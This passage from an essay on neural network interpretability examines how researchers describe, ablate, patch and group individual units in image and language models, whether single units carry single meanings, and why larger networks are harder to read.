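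Averaging works well if the examples belong together, but for a unit like mixed4e's unit 55, it mixes unrelated ones. Suppose a third of the crops show cats, a third cars and a third bees, and CLIP's lists for the three are perpendicular. The average then has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Depending on the threshold, the unit could get one of the three labels, no label, or a label for something in between that never activated it. The same framework therefore includes separate measures of how clear, polysemantic and redundant units are.

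Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, built a score specifically for units with several meanings. They took the 50 image patches that most activated each unit in the last two stages of ResNet-50, another image classifier, and sorted them into two to five clusters with CLIP's help. Their index multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

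PSI = S × Q × D

S measures how well separated the clusters are, Q measures how closely they match the image labels, and D measures how clearly each cluster matches one phrase from a list of 1,602. Each score is relative to a baseline meant to represent chance, so 0.5 means no better than chance. A unit at chance on all three has an index of 0.125.

Units in the last stage scored much higher than units in the stage before it. Pasting a patch typical of one of a unit's clusters into an image also raised the unit's activation more than pasting an unrelated patch did, so the clusters contain things that activate the unit.

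The higher scores may not mean more *unrelated* contents. The last stage of a classifier has to separate the labeled classes, so a unit there that responded to two breeds of terrier could produce two neat clusters with different labels and different names. It would then count as highly polysemantic, even though the breeds are closely related. The baseline for S is also flawed. It comes from rotating CLIP's lists at random, but a rotation leaves all the distances between patches unchanged, so the rotated patches are exactly as clustered as the originals. As described, this comparison can't show that a unit's clusters are more distinct than chance, so the evidence for polysemanticity has to come mostly from Q and D.

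*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the job of describing a language model's units among several AI agents. One lists every pattern it can find in the examples that activate a unit most strongly. A second splits the list into simple conditions, and a third groups conditions with similar meanings. For each group, another agent writes a description, tests how well it predicts the unit's activations, and rewrites it about five times.

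| Model | Average meanings per unit | Average score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The ranges cover four layers in each model. Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in nearly every case, so some of the poor fit in earlier work was probably due to the describer. Even so, a correlation of 0.66 accounts for only 44% of the variation, and a correlation of 0.39 for 15%.

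The scores don't test the number of meanings, because the agents fix the groups before any rewriting starts. In one example, a unit's groups are expressing causes and using prepositions. Someone else might merge these, since English often expresses causes with prepositional phrases like "because of". Liu and colleagues also warn that the groups may depend on the quality and variety of the examples.

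### Better scores for current models

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reported much better results in fall 2026. Cammarata, who now works there, estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

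The simplest kind of unit uses max(0, …) to remove negative values, but units in current language models such as Qwen3-32B can output large negative numbers as well as large positive ones. Each of these units passes one weighted sum through a smooth function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Each sign of the output is a pole with its own strongest examples. A unit that responds to one thing with large positive numbers and to something unrelated with large negative numbers therefore counts as two clean poles. Counting the poles separately is reasonable because a later layer can respond differently to each sign, but the share of units with two clean poles can be lower than the share of poles that are clean. If 10% of poles fail, both poles pass in between 80% and 90% of units.

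Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, tested descriptions of units in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote the descriptions after running their own experiments on each unit. The study grades them in three main ways:

- **Detection.** Given the description, a judge could tell whether a unit would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
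- **Simulation.** The researchers switched a unit off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in activations guessed from the description. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
- **Writing new text.** From the descriptions, an AI model could write passages that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

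The first figure is the least informative, because a description that is far too broad can pass the same test. Simulation is a harder and more relevant test, since errors count only as much as they affect the model. It is also fairer than correlation for a unit whose weak activations make little difference. Writing new text is a good way to check whether the describer found a real trigger, but it can't rule out others.

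All this applies to strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so the descriptions work best for roughly the strongest 6% of a unit's activity. Tigges and colleagues defend this choice by showing that the model loses little when they delete most of the weak activations. In the violin example, they could justifiably ignore plywood if its activation of 5 hardly affected the output. The strength of an activation isn't enough to show how much it affects the output.

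Estimates for the same kind of unit therefore range from one main job in 90% of cases to more than two meanings on average. The studies used different models, but much of the gap comes from how they count meanings. NeuronScope separates conditions that differ in meaning. Cammarata treats related offshoots as part of one job, and Tigges and colleagues group a unit's activations by which other units cause them and which use them. Both Goodfire studies acknowledge that the count depends on what one accepts as a single concept, and Cammarata calls any overall score "a broad pointer". Cammarata also examined a smaller set of units more closely and estimated that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

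No independent group has checked the 90% figure yet. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a labeling study to test it.

### One growing rule or an arbitrary bundle

Cammarata's larger claim is that different things end up in the same unit because the unit starts with one pattern and spreads to neighboring ones during training, a process Cammarata calls "recursive generalization". One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished unit might list "iy" and "do it yourself" as two unrelated triggers. On the superposition account, by contrast, a network that runs out of units puts features in the same unit because they rarely occur at the same time. What a unit's triggers have in common would then tell us almost nothing, because many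 other groupings would have worked about as well.

The two accounts differ on what happens when a network has too few units. If Cammarata is right, contents become coarser, and one unit covers many kinds of car. If superposition is the cause, a unit that responds to cars should also respond to something unrelated.

The main evidence comes from InceptionV1, where the superposition account began. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with more modern architectural features but the same size and training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable, with coarser concepts in the smaller ones. This is evidence against the idea that the original network mixed concepts within units only because it had too few of them.

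It doesn't rule out superposition altogether. In experiments on small networks, changing a training setting changed the number of features in superposition without changing the number of units, so changing the architecture might also affect it. The last layer of an image classifier also has an unusually narrow task, sorting photographs into about a thousand classes, while each layer of a language model has to represent far more.

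Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 whose signal seemed to spread across several unrelated dog units, and they assumed that later units recombined it. According to the essay, no later unit does so, and nobody has published another circuit with this structure. This is a strong objection to the example, because the network cannot use a feature that none of its later parts can recover.

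Superposition occurs in some networks. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues represented five features with two units, even though the features were independent random numbers and no rule could have generalized from one to the next. Researchers disagree about how often superposition occurs in models trained on real data. Units can also be polysemantic for other reasons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three, including features that are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the units, and Gupta and Kumar point to noise during training as another cause.

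Even if recursive generalization is common, it only explains how a unit got its triggers. A fine-grained model also requires being able to tell what the unit stands for on a given occasion. Suppose the violin unit spread from wood to violins, from violins to concerts, and from concerts to ticket prices. This chain would make the unit much easier to explain than an arbitrary bundle of triggers, and a researcher who knew it could guess where to look for more. But "wood" and "ticket prices" would still be as hard to reconcile as cats and cars. If both produced an activation of 5, someone who saw only the 5 could not tell which was present.

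Other researchers reacted cautiously. A news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata presents the proposal as a working hypothesis and accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

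### Several descriptions for one record

The same news summary reports that Cammarata now thinks the unit that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. This plausibly explains its response to pointed ears and perhaps to the front of a car, but less obviously its response to furry legs or bees. It also conflicts with the original judgment that there was no "subtle shared feature" behind the unit's responses.

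New images could help settle whether the unit responds to a V shape or to cats and cars. The original photographs can't, because both descriptions imply the same response to every cat or car with a V in it. If the unit responds to V shapes, a V made of two sticks should activate it, and a cat photographed from behind with no V visible should not. If it responds to cats and cars, the results should be reversed. If both images partly activated the unit, a third description would probably fit better than either, and it would also need testing.

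Tigges and colleagues' study includes a unit that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The link could be weather, since Colorado has tornadoes, or spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters. Only the weather reading would make the unit part of a detailed model of the world, and passages about tornadoes in Colorado would support both readings equally. Testing the unit on "avocado" (same ending) and "hailstorm" (related weather) would begin to distinguish them.

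The edge unit, which responds to shadows as well as object boundaries, raised the same difficulty. Freiesleben and colleagues warn against treating a unit and a concept as equivalent because they are associated. More data helps only if it includes cases where one rival property occurs without the other, and for some pairs of properties such cases rarely arise outside an experiment designed to produce them.

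Searching through more descriptions makes an accidental fit more likely. Suppose a wrong label has one chance in 1,000 of matching a unit's examples well. If a computer tries 1,602 such labels, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one matches is about 80%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares accepting an accidental match to a mistake shown in a brain-scanning study, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

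Several interpretability methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. For descriptions of units, the obvious control is to run the same describer and judge on an untrained copy of the network. A score of 0.6 for the trained units would mean a lot if the untrained units scored 0.1, but very little if they scored 0.5.

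The choice of inputs can also make units look more selective than they are. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of units and skips the rest. If a unit only receives tokens of one kind, its strongest examples will be of that kind regardless of its weights. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the units looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not be true of the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of group depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested that model.

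A description that works on 10 billion tokens of ordinary text may still fail on rare inputs. This matters because people took up interpretability research partly to explain and anticipate what models do in unexpected situations, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire studies.

Looking at how a unit affects the model's output can also narrow down its content. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a unit in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the unit's strongest examples doesn't explain the connection. But the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the unit makes the model more likely to answer "John". Cammarata describes a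 similar case in which a unit for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions until it turned out that "boat" was often the next word. The tool that flagged those functions looked only at the preceding words.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts to the output at the same moment about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that 99% of units have one meaning, because a unit could add different things on different occasions. It does suggest that some units that look polysemantic when judged by their inputs have a single effect on the output. "Makes 'John' more likely" fits the John unit's responses to both the evangelist and the software that shares his name better than any description of their subject matter. But that description is only about the name, so it gives the unit no content about the evangelist or the software.

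## What happens when single units are changed

A description of what activates a unit can be accurate even if the network never uses that unit. A perfect dog detector with outgoing weights of zero would be an extreme case, but trained models contain milder ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that some of the ways Pythia-70M, a small language model, marks plural nouns have no effect on its choice of verb.

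To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and see what happens to the output.

### Ablation, patching and attribution

Suppose a language model has to continue a sentence with "are" or "is", and its margin in favor of "are" depends on two units:

m = 4a + 2b − 3

Unit a outputs 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. Unit b always outputs 1. After "The parents", m is 3 and the model picks "are". After "The parent", m is −1 and it picks "is".

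Ablation fixes a unit's activation so that it no longer depends on the input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the two usual versions. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many inputs. Zeroing unit a after "The parents" lowers m from 3 to −1, so the model switches to "is". Zeroing unit b lowers m to 1, which makes b look half as important as a, although b carries no information about grammatical number. Mean ablation avoids this mistake because it sets b to its average of 1, which leaves m at 3.

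Activation patching, the swapping test used on the XOR networks, replaces a unit's activation with the one from a run on a different input. Copying unit a from "The parent" into "The parents" switches the answer to "is", while copying unit b changes nothing. The test can only reveal units that matter to whatever differs between the two inputs, which here is grammatical number.

Attribution estimates the effect of changing a unit without actually changing it. It multiplies the difference in the unit's activation between two inputs by the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes with that activation. Unit a scores (1 − 0) × 4 = 4 and unit b scores (1 − 1) × 2 = 0. A single backward calculation scores every unit in the network, whereas ablating each one separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

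The estimate is exact here because m is a weighted sum, but it can be badly wrong in a network with nonlinear steps. If the margin were min(1, c + d), with c and d both equal to 1, a small change to either unit would not change the margin, so both would score zero, even though removing both would take the margin from 1 to 0. Solinsky and Pakhomov hoped to use gradients as a replacement for patching that takes less compute, but found that they could not.

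Unit b has a counterpart in a real model. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, the language model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected units cut the margin of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected units had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions left the answers unchanged. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they supplied a background level that the answer depended on, but apparently no information about particular capitals.

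Patching gave a more specific result in the same study's second experiment. Asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, three small models answered "Scar". Copying in the activations of 12 units from a run on the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the answer to "Simba". Patching 12 selected units changed which answer scored higher in 28 of 32 such cases, while patching random units never did. Each selected group had much less effect on questions about other subjects. Some of the effect was only disruption, though, because activations from an unrelated question also lowered the right answer's margin considerably.

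A comparison with random units is therefore necessary but not enough. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), which studies attention heads rather than single units, adds that researchers should measure the effect on data they did not use to choose the component. Otherwise, someone who tests hundreds of components and reports the largest effect will tend to exaggerate it.

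### Early tests of readable units

The first well-known ablation results suggested that easily described units matter no more than others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit in three image classifiers a score for class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then zeroed units one at a time. (In two of the networks a "unit" was a whole set of units that look for one pattern in different parts of the image.)

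The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in a network that reads handwritten digits. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. As units were removed, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels, which suggests that networks that learn real regularities depend less on any particular unit.

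However, a unit can be readable without being class-selective. A unit that detects curved edges is easy to describe, but it may be useful for every class and so score low on selectivity. Morcos and colleagues say that their results may not extend to units selective for features like this.

Their measure of damage also averages over all classes. If a network sorts photographs into 1,000 equally common classes and a unit matters for only one of them, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues measured each class separately and found that a few units dominate the accuracy of particular classes. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original result when they removed single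 units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed several at once.

The other famous case is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that predicted whether a review was positive or negative. Alec Radford and colleagues found it in 2017 in a language model they had trained on about 86 million Amazon reviews. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained a simple classifier to judge movie reviews from the model's activations. On one collection, its accuracy was 91.8% with all the units, 91.9% without the sentiment neuron and 88.5% with only the sentiment neuron. They also tested 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron.

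The sentiment neuron carries information about sentiment, but other units carry much of the same information. The experiment doesn't show whether the language model uses the neuron, because Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion and did not test the model's own writing. A new classifier can use information in other units that the model's later steps might ignore.

Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every review reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units from 91.8% to 52.2%. The classifier must have relied at least partly on the tone of the last few words, which usually matches the tone of the whole review. Later work studied directions instead of single units. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that one direction captures most of the sentiment information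 across a range of models and tasks, and they confirmed by intervention that the models use it.

### Verb agreement in about a hundred units

By 2026 researchers could search for every unit that contributes to a behavior instead of testing one they had happened to notice. In the most careful study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the units that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject in four kinds of sentence. Some are as simple as "The parents are", and others put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each kind, they used attribution on 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units, kept the highest-ranked ones as a circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

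They scored each circuit on two measures, both based on the margin between the right and wrong form of the verb:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

The intact model's average margin is m_model. The average margin is m_circuit after mean-ablating everything outside the circuit, m_rest after mean-ablating the circuit itself, and m_none after mean-ablating both. If m_model = 5, m_circuit = 4.6, m_rest = 1.2 and m_none = 1, then faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 on completeness.

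About 100 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 units of this type were enough to control the verb, and about 200 brought both measures close to perfect. The circuits were about as small as those built from the learned features of sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had adopted because they thought single units were unreadable.

Two changes of method made circuits built from single units about as small as those built from learned features. Earlier comparisons had used the output of each feed-forward block, where a layer's units have already been mixed. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller, as one would expect if the activation function singles out the units' own directions. They also switched to an attribution method that replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations fitted to each input, which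 closed the remaining gap with learned features. The size of the circuit found therefore depends partly on how good the search is, and earlier estimates of how widely behaviors are spread across a model may have been too high.

These results count against the version of the argument from distribution on which every unit takes part in representing every content. The completeness score shows that without the circuit, the hundreds of thousands of other units are not enough to produce the right verb. The faithfulness score alone would not be sufficient evidence, because if the model stored whether the subject is singular or plural in thousands of units, 100 of them might be enough to produce the right verb while the rest held the same information.

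But the test doesn't show that the 200 units do nothing else. Arora and colleagues measured only the choice between two forms of a verb, so each unit may also help with tense, topic or spelling. The circuits also leave out attention, the part of the model that carries information from one word to another. And a list of units doesn't explain how they work together. Reaching a faithfulness of just over 80% took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked units.

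### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the same model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model presumably has to work out that the state is Texas. The researchers used attribution to pick out 257 units, then chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which an automated system had written earlier. They sorted these 23 into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

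Multiplying a group's activations by a constant could change the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 questions about state capitals, changing the activation of a single unit in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

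This is good evidence that small sets of units carry intermediate steps such as going from a city to its state. The individual units don't match the group names as closely, though. Of the two units in the "Dallas" group, one is described as responding mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" units is described as "words ending in 'un'". Perhaps the model represents Dallas by combining several broad units, as in the animal code, but the experiment can't confirm this because it changed whole groups.

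The 23 units are 9% of those the search found, and people chose them because their descriptions made sense. Nobody has shown that the other 234 are as readable. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

### Searching without choosing a task

Studies of verbs and capitals start from tasks that people find natural, but a model's computation may not be divided in the same way. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead grouped units based on the model's activity. They used attribution to find the five most influential units in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B for each of 10 million passages. They linked units that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting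 network into groups, or "communities".

The groups were tested on another 10 million passages. A group counted as necessary if zeroing it changed the model's next-word probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 0.7, and as sufficient if leaving only that group running in the layers under test changed them by 0.2 or less. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and about 0.7 if a word goes from certain to a 50% chance.

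One group of six units in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six units it is "crucial". On a sample of passages ending in "an", removing the group caused a median divergence of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept only the group and four units that are active in a wide range of contexts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 units in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

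Other groups of units determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", close parentheses, copy names from earlier in the text, or multiply. Shilov and colleagues also describe work by Feucht and colleagues, who found 28 units in one layer of the same model that add numbers and work out months, weekdays and hours. These units fall into sets that track waves of different periods. A wave with a period of ten has the same value at 3, 13 and 23, so it can encode a number's last digit. These waves are close to the Fourier-style contents that a defender of distributed codes might hope for, and researchers had to discover them before they could read the units.

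Shilov and colleagues cite Goodfire's study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which analyzed small circuits to work out the roles of individual units, as evidence of sparse computation in another model. But most of what Llama does remains unexplained. Groups of up to 128 units passed the tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of passages, and in at least twelve layers for 3.3%. Some of the 10.3% may be due to chance, because in a smaller run, groups made by shuffling units within each layer covered 2.9% of passages, compared with 9.9% for the real groups.

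The remaining 90% may involve computations spread over many units, or the method may have missed the right groups. It uses only the last position in each passage, so it can't find a group that acts partly at an earlier word. At each setting, it also assigns each unit to only one group, which would separate a unit with several functions from some of the units it works with.

### When no single unit is needed

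The six units for "an" also help explain why the early ablation studies found so little. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 passages, zeroing all other units in those layers except the four general-purpose ones.

| Units kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest unit | 0.68 |
| All except the two most important together | 0.65 |
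| None | 4.56 |

Someone who removed these units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though the strongest can do most of the job by itself. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", and it is an instance of the min(1, c + d) example in a real model. But not every group is redundant, since removing one unit from a group that copies names raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

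*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast in a language model with specially designed layers. Ablating a readable unit that distinguishes words like "the" and "of" from content words barely changed the model's predictions. But removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output, and so from every unit that contributed to it, damaged the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction.

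Changing a unit can also mislead about what that unit does, because the rest of the network may respond to the change. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, report that later parts of a language model can partly make up for a missing component, to a degree that varies with the input. They compare this with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing normally, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden loss disturbs other regions, so its effect exaggerates the silenced region's own role.

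Some units still matter more than others. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) found that 2,672 of the 36,864 units in Pythia-160M have close counterparts in GPT-2, another language model. Zeroing those 2,672 units harmed Pythia-160M's predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other units from the same layers. The presence of similar units in separately trained models may be a better guide to a unit's importance than its class selectivity.

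### From control to content

An experiment can show that a group of units controls an output without showing what the units stand for. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and recommend interventions for which rival accounts predict different results. One of Shilov and colleagues' groups promotes "each" only where the phrase "each other" is coming. This favors describing its role as promoting "each" in that phrase, rather than making "each" more likely in general. If the broader description were right, removing the group should lower the probability of "each" everywhere.

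Solinsky and Pakhomov traced grammatical number through Pythia-70M with sparse autoencoders, so their evidence is about learned features, not single units. When they removed the features for "plural" from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs, and adding these features had the opposite effect. Features for "singular" had much less effect. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results. The models probably mark plurals and treat singular as the default, much as the symmetry network encodes symmetry by leaving both hidden units off. A researcher looking for the part that means "singular" might therefore find nothing important, even though the model handles singular subjects well.

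The features for "plural" also differed from one another. One seemed to mark plural nouns for people, such as "children". Another affected the verb only when other words came between it and the subject. The hundred or so units in an agreement circuit could differ in similar ways, and a test that changes them all together would not reveal it. Finding that these units jointly determine a verb's form therefore does not yet show that each has its own content, as the fine-grained view requires.

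The clearest case of one unit, or very few, having a narrow role comes from a model trained on Sudoku. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit left. Ablating the unit or units associated with one of these cells lowered the probability of its digit by 0.59 and barely affected the other cell. The effect is specific to a part of the board that the rules of Sudoku define, so its existence isn't a guess. But the model already ranks the right digit first by its middle layers. The unit in the final layer makes the model output that digit, so "fill in this cell now" may describe the unit better than "this cell has one possibility".

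Most targets have no such rulebook, and intervening on the model can't replace one. The unit that detected the brand of a hospital's scanner would pass every test described here, but it would still track the scanner. Many of the groups in Llama-3.1-8B likewise relate more to the text itself than to its subject matter. An AI model classified 42% of the groups as common phrases, 20% as lowering the probability of particular words, and only 4% as retrieval and computation.

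Conversely, a part can correspond to the target but make no difference to the output. In Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, some attention heads have patterns that match known relationships between genes. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) reports that disrupting the best-matching heads did not affect how well the model predicted the results of altering genes. The score stayed at about 0.704, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, it also stayed at exactly 0.704 when the whole feed-forward output of three layers was zeroed. Other parts of the model may make up for everything that was removed, or the score may be too insensitive to show what the model uses.

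## Why more units make interpretation harder

Hinton's family-tree network used six units for its 24 people, few enough for Hinton to interpret some of the units by looking at their weights. The version of Llama in the verb-agreement study has about 459,000 units. Llama seems clearly harder to read, and the argument from distribution depends on this in explaining our failure by the number of units. But "many units" can mean three things. A network may have more parts, so there are more descriptions to write. It may use more units per content, so describing one unit is never enough and someone has to find the rest of its group. Or it may have more contents per unit, so a unit's activation doesn't show which content is present.

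A network can have many units, spread each item over several units, or use each unit for several items, and any one of these can occur without the others. A local code for a million items has a million units, one per item. The network that connected the rose and the steak with their smells had only eight units, and all eight took part in both associations.

Suppose a layer of n units encodes m contents and uses s units for each. The average unit then helps encode ms/n contents. With 1,000 units and 3,000 contents that use five units each, the average is 15. If the layer grew to 15,000 units and still encoded the same 3,000 contents with five units each, the average would fall to 1. Extra units could therefore make a network easier to read, provided that training does not use them to encode new contents.

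### Parts, pairs and groups

The work of describing units one at a time is proportional to their number, and a computer can do it. In 2023, researchers used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 units of GPT-2 XL. At one unit per second, that would take about three and a half days, and a network with twice as many units would take about a week. Most of the descriptions fitted badly, but the number of units was not the reason.

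Combinations grow much faster. A network with n units has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 groups of one or more units.

| Units | Pairs | Groups of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 63 |
| 12 | 66 | 4,095 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 307,200 | 47,185,766,400 | a number with 92,477 digits |

Enough computers could check all 47 billion pairs, but no amount of hardware could check all the groups. At one pair per second, a single computer would take about 1,500 years to check the pairs. A thousand computers could finish in a year and a half, and a simple calculation takes far less than a second per pair.

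Even when the size of a group of units is known, there can be too many possible groups to test. About 200 of Llama's 459,000 units were enough to control verb agreement almost perfectly, but there are roughly 3 × 10⁷⁵⁷ ways to choose 200 units from 459,000. Arora and colleagues avoided this search by scoring each unit separately and keeping the highest-scoring ones, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of units. This method can miss redundant units, because each may score zero on its own.

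### Is size enough to make a model opaque?

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) tests which properties make a network opaque by starting with a model that people can easily understand, adding one property, and checking whether the model becomes opaque. Removing suspected causes one at a time would not work, because there may be several. A book that is hard to read because of its topic and its long sentences will still be hard after an editor shortens the sentences. The starting models are a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of if-then questions, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which treats each piece of evidence as independent and combines their probabilities.

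The test covers two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot, in general, explain why it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if they cannot explain how the training data led to its parameters, the numbers it learns during training.

| Property | Test case | Inference-opaque? | Training-opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large size | A Naive Bayes classifier with millions of parameters | Yes | No |
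| Continuous values | A small Naive Bayes classifier, which already uses them | No | No |
| Nonlinear steps | A small decision tree, which already has them | No | No |
| Parts with no ready-made meaning | A small tree with a node for a compound quantity, such as mass computed from volume and density | No | No |
| Training in small batches whose order matters | A network with two parameters | No | Yes |

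Søgaard's argument about size uses a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A positive review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and we can explain the classifier's decision by saying that the four outweigh the two. A review of 100 words might contain eight positive words and four negative ones. As reviews get longer, they eventually contain more relevant words than anyone can keep in mind. Søgaard points out that some problems can't be solved by naming only the few words that mattered most. If 400 words of equal weight outweigh 200 others, a list of ten explains almost nothing about the decision.

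Søgaard concludes that size alone is sufficient for inference-opacity. He also proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits he has no proof that size is the only cause. The remedy would be to study a smaller stand-in for the network, but a smaller stand-in leaves out more. Some methods can remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 parameters out of a million.

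Kieval, by contrast, treats size as a practical obstacle to interpretation, not one of principle. A linear model with a million terms is not "fathomable", a word Kieval takes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, because nobody could step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. But each term can still be read on its own, and modelers can still run a sensitivity analysis to see how uncertainty about the parameters contributes to uncertainty about the output.

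Søgaard and Kieval partly answer different questions. Søgaard asks why the model classified a review as positive, while Kieval asks what each part of the model means. In a huge review classifier, nobody can survey all the evidence behind a decision, but the number attached to "dull" still measures how strongly that word counts against a film. Kieval's question is the relevant one here because the fine-grained view is about what the parts mean.

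The terms of a linear model stay readable because they don't interact. In a linear model with six on-off inputs, turning on the first input changes the output by the same amount in all 32 settings of the other five, so seven numbers (one for each input and a constant) describe the whole model. If the inputs interact freely, turning on the first could have a different effect in each of the 32 settings, and a complete description takes 64 numbers. With 100 inputs, a linear model needs 101 numbers, while one whose inputs interact freely could need 2¹⁰⁰.

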